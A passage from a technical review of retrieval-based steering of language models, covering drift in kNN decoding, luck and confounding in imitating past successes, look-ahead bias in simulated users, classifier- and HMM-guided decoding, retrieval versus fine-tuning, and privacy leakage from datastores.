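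Geng and colleagues tested nine tasks that they thought a model could solve by matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive, and eleven that required reasoning. They conclude that retrieval helped with the first kind and hurt the second. With the general datastore, however, average accuracy on the nine pattern-matching tasks rose only from 71.4% to 71.8% for Llama 2 and hardly changed for Llama 3. *Memory Decoder* reports a similarly small change for GPT-2 on the same nine tasks, from 67.5% to 67.2% with a Wikipedia datastore.

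The harm to reasoning was small too, but more consistent. The general datastore lowered scores in 27 of the 33 combinations of model and reasoning task, by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 points depending on the model. The textbooks also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.8% to 13.5%.

In one example, retrieval changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked how many instruments there were. The model alone correctly answered 11, but with retrieval it answered 10. The neighbours came from passages such as one that gave a number after "a total completion time of". They correctly indicated that a number should come next, but they couldn't provide the right one, which depended on the question.

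Geng and colleagues also simulated perfect retrieval by putting the test questions and their answers in the datastore. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, perplexity fell from 158 to 8, but the score for correct answers rose only from 25 to 50. The system often didn't give the right answer even when it was among the neighbours. A shop's steered model is therefore likely to have trouble calculating a refund or deciding whether an item is still under warranty.

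### What carries over to steering

Steering only needs to move the text towards a goal without making it much worse, so Wang and colleagues' results don't rule it out. Their datastores held ordinary text from the model's training data, so retrieval didn't push the output towards any particular goal. Goodtriever's datastores were designed to reduce toxicity, and they made GPT-2's text much less toxic with only a small rise in perplexity.

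More recent work supports the idea that a datastore can shift a frozen model's predictions towards a target. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used datastores of text that reflects the output of recent commercial models to bring a different model's next-word probabilities closer to those of the commercial models, in order to detect machine-written text. Given one machine-written text and one human text, the system identified the machine-written one about 99% of the time on average across eight commercial models, compared with 89% for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a model without this adjustment. Some of the improvement may come from the system's limit on how much very unlikely words affect the final score, rather than from the lookup. The system also only scored existing text, so drift couldn't arise.

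The problem of drift carries over to any method that searches at every word. Goodtriever's main tests can't rule it out, because each continuation was only 20 tokens long, compared with 256 in Wang and colleagues' study. Its two datastores might offer some protection. If the text drifts and both searches return equally irrelevant neighbours, their predictions may roughly cancel out and leave the model's own predictions mostly unchanged. But if the predictions from the two sets of irrelevant neighbours happen to differ, the ratio between them would amplify that chance difference.

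Retrieving a whole reply avoids drift within the reply, because the program searches only once and a person wrote every word. FOP-retrieval's replies were fluent as a result. But each reply becomes part of the context for the next search, so a reply about the wrong purchase can lead to another. This may be one reason raters found FOP's conversations poorly connected. JitRL should be less prone to this problem on websites, because it searches partly by the address of the current page, which the model didn't write.

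The findings on rare words matter for anyone trying to get a particular word into a conversation. "Refund" should be common enough in a shop's records for the neighbours to include it, but the name of a new product probably won't be. In principle, FOP's retrieval step handles rare words better, because a single record containing the word can be enough.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

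A decisive test would have a current model write long replies with each of two datastores of equal size, both drawn from one shop's chats. One would contain only chats that reached a chosen goal, and the other a random selection. The goal should be easy to check, such as the customer mentioning the fit of a shirt. Raters who didn't know which datastore the model had used would judge the writing. If replies written with the selected chats led to the goal more often and were equally well written, retrieval would have steered the model, even if neither version wrote better than the model alone.

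The researchers could also compare versions of the program that search at every word, once per sentence and once per reply. If drift is the main problem, the word-by-word version should get worse as replies grow longer, while the once-per-reply version should not get worse until later turns. Repeating the test with a $\lambda$ that falls as the matches get worse would show whether this simple change to the formula is enough to prevent drift.

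## Does imitating past successes bring about the desired future?

Even a well-written retrieved reply may not lead to the same success as last time. The other speaker may have been unusually cooperative, or the conversation may have gone well by chance. Methods that learn from recorded futures differ in how much such accidents affect them.

### One lucky future against the average

An invented case shows the difference. A simulated customer has five control words, and the search returns 20 similar contexts. In ten of them, the customer gave reply A. All five words came up after one of these replies, and none after the other nine. In the other ten, the customer gave reply B, and four of the words came up every time.

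| Reply | Best single future | Average future |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 words | 0.5 words |
| B | 4 words | 4 words |

FOP picks the record whose future contains the most control words, so it sends reply A because of one conversation. JitRL averages the results of each action. The average over all 20 records is 2.25, which gives A an advantage of −1.75 and B an advantage of 1.75. JitRL's rule would therefore make the model more likely to send B.

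Retrieving more records makes FOP's rule more vulnerable to luck. If one use of A in ten leads to all five words, three records of A have a 27% chance of including such a success, and 30 records have a 96% chance. Once the records include one, B can't outrank A, however reliable B is.

Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on the goal. If a conversation is useful only when all five words appear, A is better, because it works a tenth of the time and B never does. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored the share of control words that the customer used, and by that measure B is far better.

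FOP couldn't simply switch to averages, because it stores whole sentences. Few customers write exactly the same sentence twice, so most replies have only one recorded future to average. The program would first have to group replies that serve the same purpose.

Storing the highest past return can work better than averaging. In preliminary experiments by Blundell and colleagues, their game-playing program did worse when it stored ordinary returns instead of the highest ones. This approach works less well with noise. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) describes tests on simple control tasks where the rewards changed randomly, or where the program sometimes saw the same state again regardless of what it had done. On an easy task, balancing a pole on a cart, Blundell and colleagues' method learned quickly, but its estimates were too optimistic for it to succeed.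 On harder tasks, Neural Episodic Control also failed, although it keeps running estimates instead of the best result. Averaging may therefore not be enough when the records are unreliable.

### Learning to imitate luck

Researchers have studied the same problem in return-conditioned learning, which imitates the recorded actions that preceded a high total reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions, which the recorded player chose equally often. One always pays 1. Another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A model that imitates those runs will take the gamble a third of the time and lose 0.17 on average. More data won't help, because the runs it imitates don't include the losing gambles.

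Imitating successes can still improve results. The following example is adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers and a shop setting added. Staff use a good reply in 10 chats out of 100, and it leads to a sale 90% of the time. They use a weak reply in the other 90, and it leads to a sale 10% of the time. Each reply therefore produces nine sales. A program that copies a random successful chat will use each reply half the time and make a sale in 50% of its chats, compared with 18% for the staff. Always using the good reply would raise this to 90%. Comparing the replies' success rates, as JitRL does, would identify the better one.

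Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee limits how far such imitation can fall short of its target. If each of $H$ steps earns at most 1, the shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step has something other than its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recorded runs that reached the target. With ten steps, an $\alpha$ of 10% and an $\epsilon$ of only 1%, the limit is 12. The most that anyone could earn is 10, so the guarantee is empty. People's replies are much less predictable than that. This is a worst case, however, and return-conditioned methods did well in one of the paper's experiments, on 25 human demonstrations of a task with a pen. They seem to suit records of people who are already good at the task, which may describe a shop's experienced staff.

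Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of imitation reaches a goal $z$ reliably only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

where each $s$ is a state and each $a$ an action. Learning that a run reached the goal must not change the odds of how the world responded to the actions. A shop could check this in its own records, by comparing customers' answers to the same question in all chats and in those that led to a sale. The answers would almost certainly differ, since people who intend to buy tend to answer differently from people who don't.

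The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that reveal as little as possible about luck, then labels each run with its group's average return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games at its best setting, while ordinary return-conditioned imitation won 57%. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames didn't improve the ordinary method.

### When averages mislead as well

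Averaging corrects for luck, but not for hidden differences that affected both the choice of reply and the outcome. Suppose a shop has 100 customers who have already decided to buy and 100 who are only browsing. Whatever the staff write, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second buy something. The staff can tell the groups apart fairly well, and offer gift wrapping to 80 of the likely buyers and 20 of the browsers.

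Then 74 of every 100 chats with the offer end in a purchase ($80 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.1$), compared with 26 of every 100 without it. A lookup that averages outcomes would strongly favour offering gift wrapping, even though the offer has no effect on purchases in this example. A million more chats would increase the program's confidence without correcting the error.

Searching for similar contexts helps if the transcript shows which customers were likely to buy. If likely buyers have already written "I'll take it", the search will mostly compare them with each other. It can't help if the staff could tell only from the customer's full basket on another screen, which the transcript doesn't record.

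When FOP steers a customer, the hidden difference may be the customer's purpose. Suppose someone opened with "I need to send something back" and later said "oversized". An ill-fitting shirt caused both remarks, so the first didn't cause the second. Copying the first remark makes the agent respond as if there were such a shirt. That may be enough, because the program can supply the second remark itself. The method is weakest where it depends on the agent's behaviour, which the program doesn't control.

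JitRL has some protection against mistaking correlation for causation, because its own agent makes the recorded choices and the records keep much of the information the agent had. But JitRL's evaluator is given the outcome of each attempt, so it may credit a step merely because it came before a success.

### Labels taken from the finished conversation

The same kind of hindsight causes trouble in simulated users, which developers use to test a chatbot before real people talk to it. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make the particular kind of user that developers often want, such as a frustrated one. A language model reads each recorded conversation to the end and labels it, for example as "ends frustrated". Developers then train a simulator to write each user message from the label and the conversation so far.

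The label depends partly on what the old chatbot did. If it gave useless answers, it caused much of the frustration, and the simulator learns to write angry messages whenever it receives the label. A new chatbot that answers perfectly will then still get angry messages. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label gives earlier turns information about later ones.

To see how large the error is, let $h_{t-1}$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $u_t$ the user's message, $a_t$ the chatbot's answer, $z$ the label, and $P_{\text{old}}$ probabilities in the records made with the old chatbot. A perfectly trained simulator follows the same rule as filtered neighbours, with the label in place of the desired future. In the records, each message multiplied the label's probability by some factor, and the simulator multiplies the message's ordinary probability by that same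 factor.

Suppose the simulator draws labels as often as they occurred in the records. Multiplying over all $T$ turns and rearranging gives the paper's first theorem, which compares the simulated and true probabilities of a whole conversation $\tau$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z \mid \tau}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, a_t)}\right]$$

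The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the labels that the conversation might receive. Each factor is the label's probability just before the chatbot answers, divided by its probability just after. If the answer doesn't affect the label's probability, the factor is 1. Otherwise, the simulator will generally produce some conversations too often and others too rarely. The new chatbot doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the size of the error for a given conversation depends only on the old chatbot.

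In the paper's example, a user makes a vague request and a chatbot recommends one of two items. Users buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old chatbot recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "purchase" or "no purchase" therefore produces a purchase half the time. When a new chatbot always recommends the good item, the true purchase rate is 80% but the simulated rate is still 50%. The ratio of the simulated rate to the true rate is 0.625, as the theorem predicts. The simulated rate would also be 50% for a chatbot that always recommended the bad item, so it can't be used to distinguish the best chatbot from the worst.

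The second theorem concerns attempts to correct a simulation with a fixed label. For each message, one can divide the probability that a real user with that label would write it to the new chatbot by the probability that the simulator writes it. The product of these ratios over a conversation is the weight that the conversation should get. If the ratio's variance is at least $\eta$ at every turn, the variance of the weight after $T$ turns is at least

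$$(1+\eta)^T - 1$$

For example, suppose users open with request A or B equally often. The old chatbot satisfied 100% of the As and 50% of the Bs, while a stricter new one satisfies 50% and 10%. When simulating satisfied users, the simulator opens with A two thirds of the time, but the correct share for the new chatbot is five sixths. The ratios of correct to simulated shares are 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If every turn contributed a ratio with that much variance, the variance of their product would be at least 2.2 after ten turns and 9.5 after 20, and a few conversations would dominate any corrected average.

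Testing a new chatbot does not guarantee a positive $\eta$, although Tennenholtz and colleagues write that it does. If the new chatbot had halved both of the old success rates, both ratios would have been 1.

### What the simulators got wrong

The first experiments used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People wrote an average of 4.3 messages per conversation, while a simulator trained with a summary of the whole conversation wrote 7.4. The simulator also made highly detailed requests in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 11.5% for people. Look-ahead bias can't explain every difference. People gradually refined their requests in 48% of conversations and this simulator did so in 29%, but a simulator trained without any label also did so in only 32%.

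A stronger test used conversations between people and shoe-selling chatbots with different styles. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on nine of the chatbots and tested them on four others that people had also talked to. With a very terse chatbot, people wrote 11.7 words per message and the standard simulator wrote 25.4. The variance in the total number of words simulated users wrote was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 4.9 times in five-turn ones, though the last estimate is rough (95% interval 1.3 to 8.3).

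The test closest to steering measured how often users became frustrated. One simulator received the label "ends frustrated". Another received a starting mood and a profile that made it lose patience when the chatbot was wordy or kept misunderstanding.

| Chatbot | Real people | "Ends frustrated" label | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
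| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

The labelled simulator's frustration rate was about the same with every chatbot, so it couldn't be used to find out which one calmed people down. The low-patience simulator's rate differed between chatbots. There was no group of real low-patience customers to compare it with, so the 38.6% might still be wrong. With an average profile, the simulator's rates were between 9.8% and 16.6%, much closer to those of real people.

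### From trained simulators to retrieved replies

These theorems are about trained simulators, but part of the argument also applies to retrieval. A lookup could keep only the records with the desired label and copy the next message from one of them at random. With enough records very close to the present context, its choices would approach $P_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z)$, the distribution both proofs start from, so it would have look-ahead bias without any training.

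The theorems' formulas can't give the size of FOP's error, because FOP takes the record with the most control words instead of sampling from the successful ones. FOP still has the same source of error, since the number of control words in a future depends on what the recorded agent asked. Neither paper measured how much this matters for FOP, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues' simulations probably wouldn't have revealed it. Their simulated agent had learned from the same conversations that filled the datastore, so it presumably behaved much like the recorded agents. The risk is greatest with an agent who behaves differently, such as one who solves the problem before the customer has any reason to ask for a refund.

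FOP searches again at every turn, which limits the damage from one badly chosen record. But Tennenholtz and colleagues' simulators also received the updated conversation before every message, and they still showed the bias. Each new FOP search still favours a reply as if the rest of the conversation will go as it did in the record.

### Simulating a customer and persuading one

How much the bias matters depends on the purpose of the steering, because a simulation that makes an event happen can't also show whether the agent would have caused it. A simulated customer who asks for a refund whatever the trainee does is useful for practising refund requests. That customer is a poor test of which trainee handles complaints best, because good service can't change the outcome.

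A sales assistant, by contrast, is meant to increase sales, so its replies don't have to resemble those of the recorded staff. The program controls the shop's side of the conversation, and the customer decides whether to buy. Selecting for success can help, as in the example where sales rose from 18% to 50%. The danger is that the program learns which replies were given to customers already willing to buy, rather than which replies lead to sales. Tennenholtz and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, since they concern how closely simulated users match real ones. The results on return-conditioned learning do apply, and they support comparing each reply's average outcome, including failures, over copying the best conversation.

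### Control that doesn't use the ending

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose controlling a simulated user only with facts fixed before the conversation, such as the low-patience profile. A lookup could likewise filter records by the customer's order and reason for writing instead of by how the chat ended. They also trained a simulator to write down the user's current mood and intention before each message, using only the conversation so far. When they combined this with a description of the chatbot's style, the variance in word counts stayed within 7% of the human figure at every length. On WildChat, the mood-tracking simulator wrote a realistic number of messages but still refined its requests too rarely, in only 30% of conversations.

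Another option is to specify what the next message should do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, trained a simulator called UserIDA to follow one of six instructions at each turn:

- start a new task
- change the current one
- supply information
- correct the chatbot
- set its role or tone
- accept its answer.

An instruction to supply information involves no assumption about how the conversation will end. During training, a message that carried out the wrong instruction always ranked below any that carried out the right one, however well written it was. The user simulator UserIDA followed the instruction 86.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier simulator. It got every turn right in 58% of conversations, compared with 13%.

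These results show control over single messages but not over outcomes. In the multi-turn test, UserIDA wrote each message as a continuation of the original conversation, so its earlier messages never affected what the chatbot said next. UserIDA also summarises each user from recorded conversations, producing profiles of the kind that Tennenholtz and colleagues criticise, and this could reintroduce some look-ahead bias. Somebody still has to decide which instruction will lead to the goal, and retrieval might help with that. With six types of message, a lookup would have groups large enough to average, which it doesn't have with FOP's individual sentences.

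### Trials with real partners

Researchers could test directly whether retrieved replies have look-ahead bias by filling a datastore with the shoe-shop conversations from the nine training chatbots, having FOP play a customer who ends up frustrated, and running it against the other four. If the simulated customer became frustrated equally often with all four, the bias would extend to retrieval. If it became frustrated more often with the worse chatbots, as real people did, searching again at every turn might be enough to prevent the bias.

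Testing whether retrieval can bring about a sale requires real customers. At chosen points in live chats, a program could pick at random among the reply with the best single future, the reply with the best average future, and the model's unaided reply. Randomizing would make willing customers about equally common in each group, including those whose willingness doesn't show in the transcript. In the gift-wrapping example, the 48-point advantage would disappear. About 1,100 chats per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sales from 20% to 25% at the usual significance level. Many shops could collect that many in a few weeks. The chats would also make a better datastore than the old records, because the staff's guesses about each customer would not have influenced the choice of reply.

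## Retrieval compared with prompting and training

Even a datastore built from randomised trials covers only replies that somebody has tried in similar situations. A trained predictor can estimate what will follow a text even when no record resembles it. Current models also follow instructions well enough that asking for the desired future may sometimes work. A designer therefore has to decide whether a datastore is worth the work of collecting, storing and protecting its records.

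### Forecasting how a text will end

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) multiplies the model's probability for each candidate word by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have a wanted property. The rule is the same as for a frozen model with filtered neighbours, except that the classifier supplies the success rate. To train the classifier to predict this from unfinished text, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text at many points and gave every fragment the label of the whole. If "I would like to return this shirt" is labelled "polite", so are "I" and "I would".

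Combining trained predictors can work even when almost no records meet every requirement. Yang and Klein tested this by giving their system the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and having it write a second line that rhymed, had the right metre and ended a sentence. They trained a separate predictor for each requirement on 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium, almost none of which contained a correct couplet. Combining the three predictions gave a correct line 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 and 0% for GPT-2 alone. The automatic checker was so strict that it accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. A lookup that kept only records meeting all three requirements would have had almost nothing to retrieve.

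To steer text towards a topic, Yang and Klein's FUDGE uses a predictor trained to estimate whether a given word will appear later in the text. FOP estimates much the same thing by counting control words in recorded futures. Human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% for GPT-2 alone, and found them slightly more fluent than GPT-2's. Raising the logits of the topic words produced on-topic text 49% of the time and lowered fluency to 2.50 out of 5, while FUDGE scored 4.21 in the same comparison.

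FUDGE's predictor was trained on GPT-2's own writing, so it estimates what GPT-2 would write next. This avoids a weakness of recorded success rates, which describe conversations continued by people rather than by the model. But it also means the predictor has no information about how a customer would respond. A shop would have to train one on real conversations, and that predictor's estimates could then reflect correlation rather than causation, as a lookup's can.

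### Trying out futures, or calculating them

A program can let the model write a little way ahead instead of using a trained predictor. *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to get required words into a sentence. Suppose "snow" is still missing and the model slightly prefers "summer" to "winter" as its next word. The program continues the sentence from each, finds that "snow" is more likely to follow "winter", and raises the score of "winter". Results improved as the program looked further ahead, up to about five to seven words, and then got worse.

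This kind of search can be very slow. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, a 2023 paper on a competing method, timed it on sentences with three to five required words. Each sentence took between 473 and 614 seconds with a version of GPT-2 Large that hadn't been trained to write from keywords. With a version fine-tuned on pairs of keywords and sentences, each took between 8.5 and 11.4 seconds, presumably because the model used most of the keywords without the search's help.

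The competing method replaces the search with arithmetic on a hidden Markov model (HMM), a much simpler kind of language model. At each word, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state determines the probability of each word and of each possible next state. In a made-up HMM with two states, the "complaint" state produces "refund" 10% of the time and the "purchase" state never does. After each word, the HMM stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9. Let $C_n$ and $P_n$ be the chances that "refund" appears within the next $n$ words, starting from each state. Then

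$$C_n = 0.1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,C_{n-1} + 0.1\,P_{n-1}), \qquad P_n = 0.1\,C_{n-1} + 0.9\,P_{n-1}$$

with $C_0 = P_0 = 0$. Ten rounds of this give 0.51 for "complaint" and 0.22 for "purchase", and they account for every possible ten-word continuation. If the present context is 80% likely to be a complaint, the chance of "refund" is $0.8 \times 0.51 + 0.2 \times 0.22$, or about 0.45. The program can calculate this for each candidate word and multiply it by the language model's probability, as FUDGE does with its classifier.

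A plain HMM is poor at using the context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence in which a team or company fired "the coach" or "the employee" "after just one". The HMM predicts almost the same next words in both cases, although "season" fits the coach much better. Their system uses the language model's own context vector to set the starting probabilities of the hidden states and leaves the rest of the HMM fixed, so it can calculate the table of future probabilities once and reuse it at every word. In a test on toxicity, the system added 14% to decoding time, whereas methods such as DExperts took two to three times as long as the model alone.

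The table shows results for writing a sentence from a list of keywords. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words the sentence shares with sentences written by people.

| Method | Keyword requirement met | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 0.246 |
| Lookahead search | 98.8% | 0.282 |
| Plain HMM | 100% | 0.290 |
| HMM with context vectors | 100% | 0.321 |

Unlike any lookup, the HMM systems guarantee that every keyword appears, because they also track which keywords are still missing and rule out any text that would end without them. On toxic openings, the new system reduced GPT-2 Large's average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015, but a plain HMM had already reduced it to 0.016. The context vectors therefore matter more for the quality of keyword sentences than for toxicity.

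Yidou-Weng and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. Anything in the context that affects the HMM's forecast has to pass through its hidden state, so an HMM with $H$ states can carry at most $\log_2 H$ bits of information forward. The HMM in the 2023 paper has 4,096 states, so it can carry at most 12 bits, which is less than it takes to specify a four-digit order number. That may be enough to tell a complaint from a purchase, but not to forecast how a customer will react to the particular facts of a case.

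### Retrieved experience against training

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, compared retrieval with training on the same tasks from ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments carried out in text. They divided each into easy and hard kinds of task and trained models only on the easy ones, using LoRA, which learns a small set of adjustments to a model's weights. For retrieval, the program found records of a scripted expert's past attempts at similar tasks and put them in the prompt.

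Here are the success rates for Ministral 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The bottom row shows results for a model that had retrieved records in its prompt during both training and testing.

| Method | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Frozen model with records | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
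| Trained model | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained model with records | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Model trained to use records | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

On household tasks that resembled the training tasks, training beat retrieval for all four models that Ferraz and colleagues tested. They report the same for ScienceWorld, but their results include two exceptions, one of them Ministral. On the hard household tasks, retrieval beat plain training with every model, while on ScienceWorld's hard tasks the two were close. Training a model to use records gave the best result on hard tasks with all four models in the household setting and with three of the four in ScienceWorld.

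Retrieval had an advantage in the comparison on hard tasks, because the datastore contained expert attempts at those kinds of task and the trained model had never seen any. A fairer test would also have trained a model on the records of hard tasks. When the frozen model could retrieve only records of easy tasks, two at a time, it succeeded on 11% of hard household tasks, compared with 48% when it could retrieve records of both easy and hard tasks. The datastore's coverage mattered more than any other choice that Ferraz and colleagues tested.

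Retrieving more records also raised success. Across all household tasks, success rose from 39% with one record to 51% with two and 64% with four. In ScienceWorld, it rose from 27% to 35% with two records and then levelled off. Searching again at every step, as FOP does at every turn, helped in most cases when the datastore matched the tasks. With a mixed datastore and four records, however, it lowered success on hard household tasks from 65% to 56%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that replacing the records at every step removes the examples on which the agent based its earlier actions. Replacing records may also have contributed to FOP's disjointed conversations.

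The model trained to use records was still effective with only five records for each hard kind of task. On household tasks, it also benefited from a record of its own previous attempt, although all 61 of those attempts had failed. In ScienceWorld, records of its own attempts made it worse. A shop with few successful chats could therefore still benefit from retrieval, but it would need to check that the records of failed chats were helping.

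### Replacing the datastore with a small network

Storage and search time depend heavily on how much text each record covers. A method that retrieves whole replies needs one vector per turn. For 10,000 chats with ten customer turns each, vectors of 1,024 numbers would take up about 0.2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A kNN-LM needs one vector per word. *MLP Memory* reports 40 terabytes for a datastore of 5 billion tokens, which matches the size of 5 billion vectors of 4,096 numbers at the same precision.

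*MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder* both avoid this by training a small network to predict what the neighbours would have said. The program first builds the full datastore and looks up the neighbours for every position in the text, leaving out the position itself. The network then learns to match the neighbours' distribution while also predicting the word $w$ that really came next. Training minimises

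$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, p_{\text{small}}\big) - (1-\beta)\log p_{\text{small}}(w)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the balance (0.5 in *Memory Decoder* and 0.4 in *MLP Memory*). Afterwards the program discards the datastore and mixes the small network's predictions with the large model's, as in a kNN-LM.

A 4-gigabyte network replaces the 40-terabyte datastore. It produces its first word 5.6 times as fast as a kNN-LM and doesn't slow down as the collection grows. In the tests for *Memory Decoder*, the small network increased the time per prediction by 28%, while a kNN-LM increased it by 117%.

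The small network also improved accuracy more than retrieval did. With GPT-2 Small, retrieval lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.9 to 15.6, and the network lowered it to 13.4. Part of this lead may come from training the network on neighbours supplied by GPT-2 XL, a much larger model. When GPT-2 XL was also the model being improved, perplexity was 11.3 with retrieval and 10.9 with the network. The network also seems to harm predictions of ordinary words less than retrieval does. In the earlier example of a guest-starring role "on" a series, it gave "on" a probability of 40%, much closer to the model's figure than to the neighbours'.

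On five sets of factual questions, *MLP Memory* raised the average score of Mistral 7B from 32.1 to 36.1, while putting retrieved documents in the prompt raised it to 33.4. Prompting with documents still scored higher on HotpotQA, at 29.8 compared with 24.1. Updating all the model's weights on the same text lowered the average to 30.5. Such losses are a common risk of training. In *Memory Decoder*, full training on Wikipedia text lowered GPT-2's average on nine classification tasks by 6.6 points, while its small network raised the average by 2.3.

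Neither paper tested steering, and the network has major drawbacks for that purpose. An operator can't look up which record led to a word or delete a record that turns out to be wrong, and the program can't filter records by their futures once it has discarded them. A shop could train a network on chats that ended in a sale, but it would need another network for refunds. Training a network for each goal is impractical for FOP because its control words can change with every conversation. FUDGE's word predictor suits this case better because it takes the wanted word as an input.

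### How much a better prompt can replace

FOP's poor results for prompting came from GPT-2, which had never learned to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence about prompting in current models. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes URIAL, a method that used one system prompt and three examples to make untuned models follow human preferences about as well as fine-tuned ones. For goals such as a polite tone, retrieval at every word now seems hard to justify.

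Prompting doesn't always match direct control, even with models trained to follow instructions. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts images, write captions for hateful memes. Instructions lowered the maximum toxicity score from 0.249 to 0.224, and their hidden Markov model (HMM) lowered it to 0.188. Prompting a larger model might close that gap.

Instructions help least when the model lacks information about what works. Ferraz and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5-7B completed 30% of tasks on the standard ALFWorld test with instructions alone and 84% with retrieved records. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved when JitRL gave it records of its own attempts at using websites. A prompt can include an instruction to find the customer reviews, but a person or program still has to discover that they are under "Marketing". An instruction to increase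 sales contains no information about how a particular shop's customers respond to an offer.

Better instruction-following also makes retrieval more useful, since many systems put the retrieved records in the prompt. JitRL gets a small advantage from updating the logits instead, but this could shrink as models get better at using the records in their prompts. The need for retrieval to force words into text has probably fallen much further than the need for it as a source of experience.

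### Private information in the records

A datastore of customer chats contains names, addresses and complaints, and the model's output can reveal them. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measured this using about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The assumed attacker could send prompts and see completions, but had no access to the datastore or weights. The attacker prompted the model with phrases that often come before a phone number, email address or web address, then kept the 1,000 completions most likely to be memorised. A second attack tried to recover whole passages and kept 5,000 candidates.

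| System | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 20.6 | 28 | 620 |
| Emails in a datastore | 18.4 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned, with a datastore | 16.1 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a kNN-LM is more likely to leak private information than a fine-tuned model, but the evidence is weak. Five of the seven extra identifiers were web addresses, both models leaked the same number of phone numbers, and the datastore revealed slightly fewer whole passages. The increase in leakage from combining retrieval with fine-tuning is clearer, and it matters for systems like FOP, which stored the same conversations used to fine-tune its model.

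When the researchers replaced the identifiers with dummy text in both the datastore and the text used to fine-tune the model, the attack recovered none of them, with little increase in perplexity. It still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers when they cleaned only the datastore and left the model that read the prompts unchanged. Cleaning works for phone numbers because a program can recognise them by their format. A customer's description of an illness has no fixed format, and Huang and colleagues found only modest protection for such text.

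Methods that retrieve whole replies may leak private information without any attack. FOP-retrieval sends a recorded sentence word for word, so one customer's order number could appear in another conversation. If the program puts complete records in the prompt, a user may be able to get the model to repeat them. But a datastore makes it easy to delete a chat when a customer asks, whereas a model trained on the chat would generally have to be retrained to ensure that the information was gone.

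### When each approach fits

If a sentence can describe the goal, prompting is the easiest method to try. It is also one of the few options with a commercial model whose provider hides the weights and internal vectors. Users can still put retrieved records into the prompt, but they can't build a kNN-LM or an HMM that uses the model's context vectors.

A trained predictor makes more sense when a program can check whether the finished text meets the goal and few records meet it, as with the couplets. If every reply must contain a particular phrase, such as a legal notice, the HMM's guarantee is worth the extra work. Neither method helps much if the goal depends on what another person does, unless the training data includes that person's side of the conversation.

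Training the model's weights suits tasks that stay the same and have plenty of good examples, such as routine returns. A small network that imitates neighbours suits a large body of text that seldom changes. Both become a burden if products and policies change every week, because each change requires more training.

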